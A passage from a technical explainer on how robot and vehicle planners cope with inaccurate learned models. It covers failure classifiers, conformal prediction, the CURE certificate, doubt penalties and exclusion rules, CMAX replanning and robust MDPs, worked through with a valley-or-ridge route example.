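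### Learning from past failures

From records of a model's errors, a program can learn to recognise the circumstances in which the model goes wrong. *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning* (McConachie, Power and colleagues, 2020) does this for a robot moving a rope with two grippers. Simulating a rope is slow, so the planner models the rope as an elastic band stretched between the grippers. The band has no slack, so the planner cannot predict that the slack part of a real rope will catch on a hook.

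McConachie and colleagues made 4,190 plans with the band model and ran them in a detailed simulator. They labelled a step reliable if the predicted and actual bands matched both before and after it, and unreliable otherwise. Of the 562,177 steps, 32 per cent were unreliable. They trained a neural network on nine-tenths of the steps, and it labelled 91 per cent of the rest correctly, compared with about 68 per cent for calling every step reliable. Over seven simulated scenes with 30 trials each, the planner succeeded 158 times with the classifier and 89 times without it. In one scene with an awkward hook, the classifier raised successes from 0 to 20. All the training data came from a single scene and one length of rope, so the classifier had learned something that also applied outside those conditions.

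The classifier also made mistakes. When McConachie and colleagues banned every step it labelled unreliable, the planner sometimes could not leave its starting position, so they let through about one in 9,000 of those steps at random. The training labels marked a step as unreliable if the plan had already gone wrong earlier, and the classifier learned to avoid contact with objects in general, even though many rope tasks require contact. In some scenes, some less accurate classifiers led to equally good or better plans.

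Later work changed what the program learns and how it gets its data. *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models* (2022) predicts the size of the model's error instead of a yes-or-no label, so the user can allow more error in tasks that tolerate it. A planner that avoids a region gets no data there to correct an overestimate of the model's error, so *Focused Adaptation of Dynamics Models for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2022) adds exploratory actions. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (2024) is designed to choose informative trials, because real failures can be expensive or dangerous, for example in welding. Some recent planners don't use a classifier; *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), for example, relies on replanning to correct the model's errors.

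World models create a further mismatch because the planner applies the classifier to imagined states. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) warns that a classifier trained only on real states may be poorly calibrated on imagined ones. Its remedy is to include imagined states in the training. For the valley, the more basic obstacle is that nobody has driven on soft ground, so there are no failures to learn from.

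A classifier can also learn to predict bad outcomes rather than prediction errors. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated robot crossing an arena with 12 obstacles, 4 of them moving. The planner scored each candidate path by its predicted distance to the goal plus a risk term. Without a risk term, the robot collided in 26 per cent of 200 episodes. Ensemble disagreement as the risk term raised this to 34 per cent, while a small classifier trained on past collisions lowered it to 14 per cent and distance to the nearest obstacle lowered it to 1 per cent. The three risk terms identified collisions with AUCs of 0.60, 0.97 and 1.00, in that order.

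Wang concludes that model uncertainty fails as a risk signal because it is high where the next state is hard to predict, whereas collisions happen at the edges of obstacles. A well-mapped cliff edge is still dangerous, and an unexplored meadow may be safe. The rise from 52 to 68 collisions could partly be chance, but disagreement clearly didn't help. However, disagreement was the only term in the planner's cost that could discourage collisions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using model uncertainty in place of a penalty for known hazards, and weaker evidence against using it alongside one. Wang also limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and failures are abrupt, and notes that penalties for model uncertainty work better in smooth, fully observed tasks.

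### Turning past errors into intervals

A doubt score of 3 means nothing until someone relates it to hours. Conformal prediction does this using a record of past errors. Suppose the planner has 99 drives that were not used to fit the model, and sorts their forecast errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 0.7 hours, the interval for a new 6-hour forecast runs from 5.3 to 6.7 hours. If the new drive is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 drives is equally likely, then its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the chance that its actual duration falls within the interval is at least 90 per cent. As *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) explains, the method makes no assumption about the model or the shape of the distribution.

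The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all cases. If nine trips in ten are on firm ground and the tenth is on sand, an interval that always holds on firm ground and never on sand satisfies it. Even when the ground is the same, a planner's choices are not exchangeable with past drives. In the previous section's example, the three routes are equally long and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 hour. If the route is fixed in advance, the trip has a 90 per cent chance of taking no more than 1.28 hours longer than forecast. If the planner picks the route with the lowest forecast, the chance falls to $0.9^3$, or 73 per cent, because all three forecasts must avoid being too low by more than 1.28 hours.

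Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used data from a real robot arm to measure how changing the policy affects the coverage of prediction intervals. They kept the world model fixed and drew samples from 192 recorded transitions. They calibrated 90 per cent intervals on samples that favoured small movements, then tested them on samples that favoured large ones, which the model predicted less well. As the difference between the two samples grew, coverage fell to 55 per cent.

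| Difference between the samples | Ordinary coverage | Reweighted coverage | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Small | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Large | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Reweighting counts each past case according to how much more common it will be under the new policy. If gravel made up 5 per cent of past driving and will make up 50 per cent of future driving, each past gravel drive counts ten times and every other drive about half. For a policy, the weight is

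$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $d$ is how often the vehicle is in state $s$ and $\pi$ is how often it takes action $a$ there. The planner can estimate the weights without knowing any of the new outcomes. The cost is that a few cases end up carrying most of the weight, which is why the last column of the table shrinks.

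Mittal and Gupta drew both samples from the same 192 transitions, so every large movement in the test also occurred in the calibration data. The method requires this overlap. If the past drives include no soft ground, no weight can make up for the missing data. A planner that gives the valley an enormous weight gets an infinitely wide interval, which is correct but doesn't help it choose a road.

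Researchers often use conformal prediction to set the cut-off for another detector. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses it to decide how unfamiliar a state may be before the planner has to avoid it, and *Pixels to Proofs* uses it to set the size of the ellipsoid around the known data. The guarantees in both papers depend on exchangeability.

### The CURE certificate

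A planner may not need to know the error everywhere if it can establish that its own choice is good enough. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose a certificate for this as part of a procedure called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore). They use world models that generate a video of what will happen after an action. For each fixed alternative $b$, the certificate is

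$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert$$

The first term is the model's estimate of how much better the planner's choice is than $b$. The second is a penalty for error, in which $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's typical error in comparing actions, measured on validation data. The weight $\hat\alpha$ is how often a policy takes an action divided by how often the training data contain it, so the penalty grows when the planner favours rare actions. The model passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every alternative.

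For the two roads, the model predicts that the valley saves 4 hours. Suppose $\hat\varepsilon$ is 0.5 hours. If a share $p$ of the recorded drives took roads like the valley, the norm is $\sqrt{1/p + 1/(1-p)}$. If half the drives took such roads, the norm is 2, the penalty is 1 hour, and the certificate is plus 3 hours. If only 1 per cent did, the penalty is about 5 hours and the certificate is about minus 1 hour, so the valley fails unless the tolerance is more than an hour. As $p$ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. Unlike disagreement, the certificate doesn't depend on several models giving different answers where data are missing.

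Kim and colleagues tested it on Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes blocks around a table. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. In simulation, 22 per cent of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. When the same share of decisions was picked by a standard measure of video quality, those picked had a higher average regret than the others, 0.49 against 0.26.

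The pass rate was 37 per cent when a quarter of the recorded clips in the training data departed from a default action, and 4 per cent when one in 200 did. A route through somewhere like the valley would therefore nearly always fail certification, and the failure would not show whether the floor is soft. For a single decision, the guarantee also covers only alternatives with enough data, so the valley could still be faster even if the ridge were certified.

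These tests compared the certificate as a detector mainly with video quality, which is a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues also compared the full CURE procedure with a rule that scores each action by a cautious estimate from ten models. CURE had lower regret at every level of data coverage (0.385 against 0.428 at the lowest), but it also retrains the model and runs extra predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the certificate's effect. The experiments involve choosing one action at a time, and extending the method to routes would require dealing with errors that build up over many steps.

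### A test on held-out ground

Anyone with a log of past trips and a simulator or a safe test site can check a doubt score before relying on it. The tester first removes one kind of ground, such as everything above a certain moisture level, from the data used for training, tuning and calibration. Removing drives at random makes the test too easy, because similar drives remain in the data. After retraining the model and the detector, the tester sets trips on which the removed ground offers a shortcut. The planner chooses a route for each trip, and the tester records the route's doubt score before anyone drives it. The test has to use routes the planner chose, because a planner tends to pick routes that the model overrates.

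The tester then drives both the chosen route and the main alternatives, and computes two AUCs, one for large prediction errors and one for planning failures. A planning failure might be a trip that took at least an hour longer than the best alternative. If the valley takes 9 hours instead of the predicted 6, the forecast is off by 3 hours but the valley is still the right choice, whereas if it takes 11, the plan has failed. Overall prediction error can also be low even when the model is wrong about what matters for the task. In one simulated running task, Vakalis found that three world models predicted the general effect of an action well but got its effect on speed, the quantity that mattered, almost entirely wrong.

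Wang suggests rejecting any score with an AUC below 0.65. The score should also predict failure better than a trivial measure such as route length, since longer routes fail more often anyway. In a test with only 10 failures and 30 successes, an AUC of 0.70 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the score may be no better than chance. The tester should repeat the test on other kinds of ground, because a score that detects mud may miss ice. Trips over the same patch tend to fail together, so forty trips across one wet field provide much less evidence than forty across different fields.

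## Adding a cost for doubt, or ruling the region out

A doubt score shows where a forecast is weak, but the planner still has to decide how many extra hours of driving it is worth to stay away from there. One option is to charge for doubt. The planner multiplies the score $u$ by a number $\lambda$, adds the result to the predicted cost, and searches for the cheapest plan as before:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

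Suppose five models forecast the valley crossing, and this time one forecast reflects some sign of soft ground. Four predict 6 hours and the fifth predicts 20. The mean is 8.8 hours and the standard deviation, which serves as the doubt score, is 5.6 hours. All five predict 10 hours for the ridge, so its doubt score is zero. Adding the doubt score, weighted by $\lambda$, to the mean gives a total of $8.8 + 5.6\lambda$ for the valley and 10 for the ridge. The ridge's total is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds $1.2/5.6$, or about 0.21.

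The number $\lambda$ sets how much extra predicted driving time the planner will accept to avoid one hour of standard deviation. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it accepts up to half an hour. At $\lambda = 0.21$, it treats the valley as equal to a road that is certain to take 10 hours. Filos (2022), in the thesis *Planning with learned ignorance-aware models*, calls objectives adjusted for ignorance in this way "knowledge equivalents".

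The rate $\lambda$ only makes sense for a particular score, so a value copied from another project is close to meaningless. If the planner used the variance instead, which is 31.4 square hours, it would choose the ridge once $\lambda$ reached 0.04. If it added the penalty to the nominal forecast of 6 hours instead of the mean, it would choose the ridge once $\lambda$ reached 0.71.

The mean of 8.8 hours already allows for soft ground, because one of the five models predicts it. If the five models are reliable and the goal is the shortest average trip, the planner should set $\lambda$ to zero and take the valley. Setting $\lambda$ above zero can make sense because the lowest of several forecasts tends to be too low, and because arriving ten hours late may do more harm than arriving four hours early does good.

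The standard deviation is a crude measure of harm, though, because it also counts outcomes that are better than expected. If four models predict 9 hours for the valley and the fifth predicts 2, the mean is 7.6 hours and the standard deviation is 2.8. At $\lambda = 1$, the valley's penalised time is 10.4 hours, so the planner takes the ridge even though all five models predict that the valley is faster.

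Adding a penalty at each step can also distort the total. For example, the valley might be divided into four stretches that each take 1.5 hours on firm ground and 5 on soft, with a 0.2 probability of being soft. Each stretch has a standard deviation of 1.4 hours, so the penalties add up to $5.6\lambda$. That total is right if the stretches are either all firm or all soft. If each stretch is soft independently of the others, the standard deviation of the crossing is 2.8 hours, and the total penalty is twice what it should be.

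### Where λ comes from

Arruda, Mathew and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, set the penalty for uncertainty by hand. Their planner pushed a box towards a goal, and its cost function included 115 times the predicted standard deviation. In simulation, the box went straight to the goal without the penalty and detoured around the uncertain area with it. The planner dropped the penalty after 150 pushes. They say the main difficulty was balancing the penalty against the distance to the goal, and they report better results from a second method that first finds a path with little uncertainty and then follows it. They tested whether the planner avoided uncertainty only in simulation. Their measure of uncertainty also combines randomness with lack of data.

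Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derived the rate from theory. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. They subtract $\lambda u$ from the reward, which is the same as adding it to the cost. Their argument starts from one step of a plan. The model gives the wrong probabilities for the next state, so it also gives the wrong expected remaining cost. Adding up these one-step errors along the states the plan visits in the model gives exactly the difference between the real and the predicted cost of the whole plan. If $u$ is at least as large as the error in the probabilities, and a constant $B$ limits how much that error can matter for the remaining cost, then

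$$\text{real cost} \;\le\; \text{predicted cost} + \lambda \sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t), \qquad \lambda = \gamma B,$$

where the sum is an average over the model's predicted runs and $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps. The penalised cost is therefore an upper limit on the real cost, and a plan that keeps it low cannot turn out badly.

In the example there is no discounting, and the remaining time at the valley entrance is either 6 or 20 hours, so $B$ is 14. The nominal model gives firm ground a probability of 1. If the probability of soft ground is known to be at most 0.2, the penalty is $14 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ hours and the limit is $6 + 2.8 = 8.8$ hours. If nothing is known about the valley floor, $u$ has to be 1 and the limit is 20 hours, which is the valley's worst case. The penalty rule therefore becomes worst-case planning for ground that nobody has visited, provided the error estimate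 doesn't understate the uncertainty.

The general-purpose constant in *MOPO* is very cautious. For rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, $\lambda = 99$, so a 1 per cent error in the probabilities cancels almost all of the largest possible reward for a step. The proof also assumes that $u$ is never smaller than the real error. Yu and colleagues' program replaces $u$ with an estimate based on the variance that the learned model predicts, and nothing guarantees that this estimate is large enough.

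The five models that agreed in the previous section predicted between 5.8 and 6.2 hours, so $\lambda$ would have to be about 28 for the planner to choose the ridge. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty for the ensemble in which one model disagreed would be nearly 160 hours. No single value of $\lambda$ can correct a score that is far too low for some errors and reasonable for others.

Yu and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones on standard tests and on two tasks unlike those in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the penalty in the same form, usually with disagreement among models as the score. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that a well-calibrated score and a well-chosen $\lambda$ should in theory lead only to safe improvements, but finds that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when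 the records include the expert's own behaviour.

Most people now choose $\lambda$ by trying several values. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) did this in *Offline Robotic World Model*, where they trained walking policies for a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, inside a learned model and penalised disagreement among five prediction heads. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but in the evaluation the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. At 2 or above, the policies stayed where the model's uncertainty was low and became too conservative. The best results came from values in between.

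Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, repeated the experiment on a simulated ANYmal D. A higher $\lambda$ again narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and in the simulator, and it also lowered the reward in the model. This is a partial replication, because the published code did not cover offline training, and Zymla and colleagues had to rewrite it and use their own data. A narrower gap means that the forecasts are more accurate, but it doesn't show that the robot performs well, since a robot that stands still could match its forecast perfectly.

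Both experiments compared values of $\lambda$ by running the policies outside the learned model, which someone with only old records cannot do. For the valley, the planner could use the test on held-out ground described above and pick the $\lambda$ that gives the shortest real trips, but the result would apply only if the valley resembles the held-out ground.

### Ruling the region out

The alternative is to forbid plans from entering regions where the doubt score is above a threshold. *MOReL* (2020), which appeared at about the same time as *MOPO*, divides all states and actions into known and unknown. It then plans in a modified version of the problem, where every unknown action leads to an extra state called HALT, which carries a large penalty and has no exit. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual test is whether an ensemble's predictions differ by more than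 a set amount. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the two methods otherwise work in much the same way.

With a threshold of 5 hours on the standard deviation, the planner excludes the valley, whose standard deviation is 5.6. It also avoids the valley under a penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, which brings the valley's total to 11.6 hours. If a landslide lengthens the ridge road to 30 hours, the planner switches to the valley under the penalty rule but not under the exclusion rule. Yu and colleagues give a similar argument for the penalty rule: a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground, whereas HALT ends the run at the first one.

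But a sufficiently optimistic forecast can outweigh a penalty. Suppose a fault makes four of the five models predict 1 hour for the valley, while the fifth still predicts 20. The mean falls to 4.8 hours and the standard deviation rises to 7.6. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the valley's penalized time is now 8.6 hours, so the planner chooses it over the ridge even though the models disagree more than before. The exclusion rule still rejects the valley. Since planners tend to find the plans that a model overrates, this is a serious argument for excluding regions where disagreement is very high.

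Ruling out unknown regions fails when no route remains, as sometimes happened with the rope planner of McConachie and colleagues. HALT also prevents the planner from taking into account what lies beyond the unknown ground, so if both roads cross such ground, the planner cannot tell which one reaches the destination sooner.

### CMAX: replanning after a surprise

Penalties and exclusions both require a doubt score before departure. CMAX, a method from Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, does without one. It starts by using the model everywhere and raises costs only where the model has already made a mistake:

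1. Plan the cheapest path from the current state to the goal, using the model and the current costs.
2. Take the first action on that path.
3. Compare the state the robot has reached with the state the model predicted.
4. If they differ, raise the cost of that action in that state to $|S|$, the number of states.
5. Plan again from the robot's new position, and repeat until it reaches the goal.

The new cost is $|S|$ because ordinary actions cost at most 1, so even a path that visits every state once costs no more than $|S|$. CMAX therefore tries every path without a known error before it repeats a mistake, which works like excluding the known errors. Once no such path is left, the cost works like a penalty, and the planner picks the path with the fewest known errors.

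CMAX never corrects the model. Suppose a robot arm cannot lift an object because the object is heavier than the model assumes. CMAX only needs to detect that the arm did not rise, whereas correcting the model would require working out that the mass is wrong and then estimating it. In the thesis slides *Inaccurate Models and How to Use Them*, Vemula points out that engineers already raise costs around problem areas, and presents the work as an explanation of when and why this succeeds.

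If the planner searches all the states before each action, the robot reaches the goal in at most $|S|(|X|+1)$ steps, where $X$ is the set of all mispredicted state-action pairs. The costs don't change between discoveries of mispredicted pairs, so the robot follows a shortest path and never visits a state twice during that stretch. Each stretch has at most $|S|$ steps, and there are at most $|X|+1$ stretches. If the planner has time to search only a few states before each action, the limit is $|S|^2$ steps.

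Both limits hold only if the robot always has a path to the goal, from wherever it is, that contains no known error, though the path may contain errors the robot has not found yet. The method also assumes that the robot can reach the goal from every state and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Without this last assumption, a single gust of wind could make the model look wrong about a good road.

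How long the vehicle takes to cross the valley depends on what the program learns from one surprise. If we divide the valley floor into 60 stretches, the model predicts that the vehicle will cover 10 an hour, but on soft ground it covers 3. After an hour it is at stretch 3 instead of stretch 10, and CMAX raises the cost of driving forward from the entrance. Driving forward from stretch 3 is a different state-action pair, which has not failed yet, and the model predicts that the remaining 57 stretches will take 5.7 hours. The vehicle drives on, falls short of the prediction again every hour, and takes all 20 hours to cross.

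For large problems, Vemula and colleagues therefore raise the cost of the same action in all states within distance $\delta$ of the error. They also ignore differences too small to matter. If $\delta$ covers the whole valley, the vehicle turns back after the first hour, needs another hour to reach the fork, and takes the ridge, for 12 hours in total. With a 0.2 probability of soft ground, the expected time is $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 12 = 7.2$ hours, compared with 8.8 for driving on regardless. If $\delta$ is too large, however, the program also penalises good ground. In the experiments, both very small and very large values made the robot slower. Vemula and colleagues list the need to tune $\delta$ for each task as a limitation.

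In the main experiment, a simulated gripper pushed a cube around obstacles missing from the model. CMAX reached the goal in 80 per cent of 20 trials. Two methods that learned to correct the model reached it in 15 and 50 per cent. Q-learning, which learns from experience the total cost that follows each action in each state, reached it in 45 per cent. A planner given the obstacles' positions reached it in 85 per cent. With so few trials, CMAX's lead over the best learning method, 16 successes to 10, could partly be luck. When the model was accurate, all the methods succeeded in 90 to 95 per cent of trials.

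CMAX also worked on a real robot arm. The arm had to carry a heavy dumbbell past an obstacle, but the model treated the dumbbell as light. The arm could not lift it over the obstacle, and after a few failed attempts went behind the obstacle instead. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object.

The results were less favourable on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with patches of ice. A robot that moves left or right on ice slides two cells instead of one, and the model does not include the ice. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal over 50 runs.

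| Share of icy cells | CMAX | Planner that corrects its model | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 78 | 3,914 |
| 40% | 231 | 219 | 1,220 |
| 80% | 2,869 | 2,185 | 996 |

On a grid this simple, the program can correct each wrong prediction as soon as it finds it, and this worked at least as well as avoiding the cell. At 80 per cent ice, the model was wrong so often that Q-learning needed only about a third as many steps as CMAX. Even so, CMAX's 2,869 steps are far below the theoretical limit, which is 100 million for 10,000 states and a short search.

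A fixed distance $\delta$ only helps near the place where the error occurred. Faroni and Berenson (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Inaccurate Models*, compare surroundings instead, so that a robot that has hit one obstacle becomes more careful around others. Their planner gives each possible movement $\tau$ the cost

$$c(\tau) = d(\tau) + p(\tau)\,C + (1 - p(\tau))\,e(\tau),$$

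where $d$ is an estimate of the model's error made in advance, $C$ is a fixed penalty, and $e$ is the average error of similar movements so far. The probability $p$ that the movement is unreliable is high if it resembles one that went unexpectedly wrong. In two simulated scenes, the robot reached the goal in 97 and 75 per cent of trials, compared with 40 and 27 per cent for a planner that did not adapt. On a real arm carrying a dumbbell, the figures were 46 and 27 per cent over 30 trials, a difference that could be chance.

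The formula has no term for time or distance, so the planner minimises doubt alone, as if $\lambda$ were extremely large. It would take the ridge however long it was. Faroni and Berenson also had to define by hand what counts as similar surroundings. A definition that included slope and colour but left out moisture would not help a driver recognise the next soft valley.

### When every route crosses the bad region

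Vemula and colleagues admit that CMAX would fail to open a spring-loaded door in a reasonable time if the model left out the spring. However the robot pushes, the door doesn't move as the model predicts, so CMAX raises the cost of every useful action. Similarly, when a vehicle is already on the ice, CMAX raises the cost of each action the vehicle tries there, including the ones that would take it off the ice.

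Avoiding places where the model was wrong also wastes time on repeated trips. Suppose the valley floor slows the vehicle only slightly, so the crossing takes 8 hours. The vehicle is still behind its predicted position, so CMAX marks the valley as mispredicted and routes the vehicle over the 10-hour ridge on every later trip. A wrong prediction is a reason to measure the real travel time, which the vehicle has already done by crossing the valley.

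Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020), in *CMAX++*, make use of this experience. When an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to an unexpected state $s'$, the program records

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + V(s'),$$

which is the cost of the action plus the estimated remaining cost from the state the robot actually reached. In later searches, the planner uses the recorded value for that action and the model for every action that has not yet gone wrong. In the example, it records 8 hours for the valley and keeps using it. If the crossing had taken 20 hours, it would record 20 and switch to the ridge.

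The recorded values are inaccurate at first, because $V(s')$ still comes partly from the faulty model. The robot may need many attempts to correct them, and in that time CMAX would often have found a way round. Adaptive CMAX++ therefore calculates both a CMAX plan and a CMAX++ plan. It follows the CMAX plan as long as its cost is at most $\alpha$ times the cost of the CMAX++ plan, and it lowers $\alpha$ towards 1 over successive trips. Suppose the ridge takes 10 hours and the recorded value for the valley is 8. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the limit is 12 hours, so the vehicle takes the ridge. At $\alpha = 1.2$ the limit is 9.6, so it takes the valley.

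Vemula and colleagues tested the three methods on a simulated robot driving laps of a track with five icy patches that it could not avoid. They used ten versions of the track and set a goal of 200 laps on each. CMAX was faster than CMAX++ in the first laps, but then got stuck on the ice and finished all 200 laps on only 2 of the 10 tracks. CMAX++ and its adaptive version finished on all 10, and the adaptive version was the fastest throughout.

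In another test, a simulated arm had to lift a heavy object onto a higher table 20 times in each of five set-ups. CMAX completed all 20 lifts in only one set-up. CMAX++ completed them in all five, and its average fell from 17 steps on the first lift to 10.8 on the twentieth. A method that corrected the model from nearby examples also completed every lift. It averaged 40.6 steps on the first lift but 12.4 on the twentieth, so most of the advantage of CMAX++ came early. For a robot that will repeat a task thousands of times, learning a better model may be just as good.

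CMAX++ is guaranteed to reach the goal even when every path contains known errors, provided the model is optimistic, meaning that it never overestimates the lowest cost of reaching the goal from any state. It then reaches the goal in at most $|S|^3$ steps on each trip and, after enough trips, settles on the best route. The valley model is optimistic because 6 hours is the shortest the crossing can take.

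A penalty for doubt can break this condition. At $\lambda = 1$, the five models' forecast for the valley becomes 14.4 hours, so the vehicle takes the ridge on every trip and never tests whether the valley floor is firm. If it is firm, that would waste 40 hours over ten trips. If the vehicle is likely to make the trip many times, this is a reason to leave doubt unpenalised at first, as long as the vehicle can get back out of whatever it drives into.

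## Planning for the worst model in a plausible set

The rate $\lambda$ in a penalty for doubt and the threshold for an exclusion are both hard to justify. A planner can avoid choosing either by specifying a set of plausible models, called the uncertainty set, and picking the plan whose worst result across that set is best. Such a plan is called robust.

Suppose the planner considers any probability of soft ground from 0.1 to 0.4 plausible. The valley's expected time then ranges from 7.4 to 11.6 hours. A robust planner uses 11.6 and takes the 10-hour ridge, even though the valley's expected time is only 8.8 hours at the best guess of 0.2. Only the upper end of the range affects the choice. The two roads have equal expected times at a probability of 4/14, or about 0.286, so the planner would take the valley if it could rule out any higher probability.

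Whether a planner ought to prepare for the worst model is a question about decision rules. Computing the plan is a separate problem. On a map with many junctions, the planner puts the worst case inside the shortest-path equation:

$$V(s) = \min_{a}\;\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Big[\,c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of plausible next-state probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. An MDP with such sets is a robust MDP. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, call this kind of planner "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". It still averages over chance, and assumes the worst only about the model. (For some sets, this worst-case average is also a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of costs into one number.)

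The valley's worst-case time therefore depends on whether the planner treats firm or soft ground as a matter of chance. With a range of probabilities for the two, the worst expected time is 11.6 hours. With "firm" and "soft" as separate models, the worst time is 20 hours. The planner would choose a 10-hour ridge over the valley in either case, but would choose a 15-hour ridge only with the separate models.

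The maximum seems to require a search through infinitely many models, but for probability intervals the planner only has to sort the next states by cost. It gives each one its lowest allowed probability, then hands out the rest, starting with the most expensive state and moving to the next when that one reaches its upper limit. This produces the worst case because moving probability from a cheaper state to a more expensive one always raises the average. Here is an example with a third kind of ground:

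| Ground | Remaining time | Allowed probability | Starting value | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 20 hours | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Damp | 9 hours | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Firm | 6 hours | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The starting values add up to 0.6. Soft ground takes 0.3 of the remaining 0.4 and reaches its limit, so the last 0.1 goes to damp ground. The worst expected time is 12.2 hours.

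### Building the set from data

The interval can come from a count of comparable valleys. In each row of this table, a fifth of the valley floors were soft, so the best guess for the chance of a soft floor is always 0.2 and a nominal planner would always take the valley. The robust planner uses the upper end of the standard exact 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Soft floors observed | Upper end | Worst expected time | Road |
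|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 56% | 13.8 hours | Ridge |
| 20 in 100 | 29% | 10.1 hours | Ridge |
| 200 in 1,000 | 23% | 9.2 hours | Valley |

If this way of building the set produces one that contains the true probabilities in 95 per cent of datasets, then in at least 95 per cent of datasets the robust plan's true expected cost is no higher than the planner's worst-case figure. Grand-Clément gives this guarantee as an exercise. It holds because, when the true model is in the set, a plan's expected cost under that model cannot exceed its highest expected cost across the set. This is true of every plan at once, including the one the planner picks after seeing the data, so the optimizer's curse does not undermine the guarantee.

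The plausible set has to contain all the true probabilities at the same time. If a map has 100 uncertain transitions and each has its own independent 95 per cent interval, the chance that all 100 intervals are right is about 0.6 per cent. A simple remedy is to use 99.95 per cent intervals, so that all 100 are right together at least 95 per cent of the time. For two soft floors in ten, this raises the upper end of the interval from 56 to about 77 per cent. Guaranteeing that the set covers every transition in a large map can therefore make the planner very cautious at each junction.

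Instead of intervals, many planners use a distance, and include every model within $\epsilon$ of an estimate $\hat P$. The choice of distance matters most when the estimate gives some outcome a probability of zero, as the nominal model does for soft ground. One common distance adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities. The distance from (firm 1, soft 0) to (firm 0.6, soft 0.4) is then 0.8, so a set with $\epsilon = 0.8$ allows soft ground a probability of up to 0.4. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p \log(p/\hat p)$, which is infinite if $p$ is positive anywhere that $\hat p$ is zero. No value of $\epsilon$ then brings soft ground into the set, so the robust planner still scores the valley at 6 hours. The Burg entropy, which Ho and colleagues also cover, avoids this problem by swapping the two distributions in the formula.

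No distance helps if the planner has no state for an outcome at all, such as the crust over mud.

### Picking the worst case separately at each state

The robust equation uses the worst plausible probabilities at each state separately. This is valid if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the set of plausible probabilities at one state doesn't depend on the probabilities at other states. The name comes from geometry, where the possible pairs of $x$ and $y$ fill a square if each can independently be anything from 0 to 1, but form only its diagonal if $x$ and $y$ have to be equal.

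Suppose a route has two legs. The first crosses a marsh and takes 2 hours if the ground is frozen and 7 if it has thawed. The second climbs a slope that is slippery when frozen, and takes 7 hours frozen and 2 thawed. The whole route takes 9 hours in either case, while another road always takes 10. A rectangular planner works backwards from the destination and assumes the worst case for each leg separately. It assumes frozen ground on the slope and thawed ground in the marsh, at 7 hours each, so it scores the route at 14 hours and chooses the 10-hour road. If the ground stays frozen or thawed for the whole trip, this choice adds an hour every time and gives no protection in return. The score of 14 would be right only if the ground could freeze during the trip.

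Working backwards reuses one value for each junction. This gives the true worst case only if a single model in the set is the worst at every junction at once. A rectangular set always contains such a model, because the planner can combine the worst pieces from each junction and the result is still in the set. In the example of the frozen and thawed road, the model assembled this way is not in the set.

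Grand-Clément explains this by comparing the choice of policy with the choice of model. An ordinary MDP is easy to solve partly because the planner can choose its action in one state without restricting its actions in the others. Finding the worst model for a fixed policy is a similar problem, in which an imaginary opponent chooses the probabilities in each state to make the trip as long as possible. A rectangular set lets the opponent choose independently in each state too, so the same algorithms find the worst model.

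### Less cautious sets

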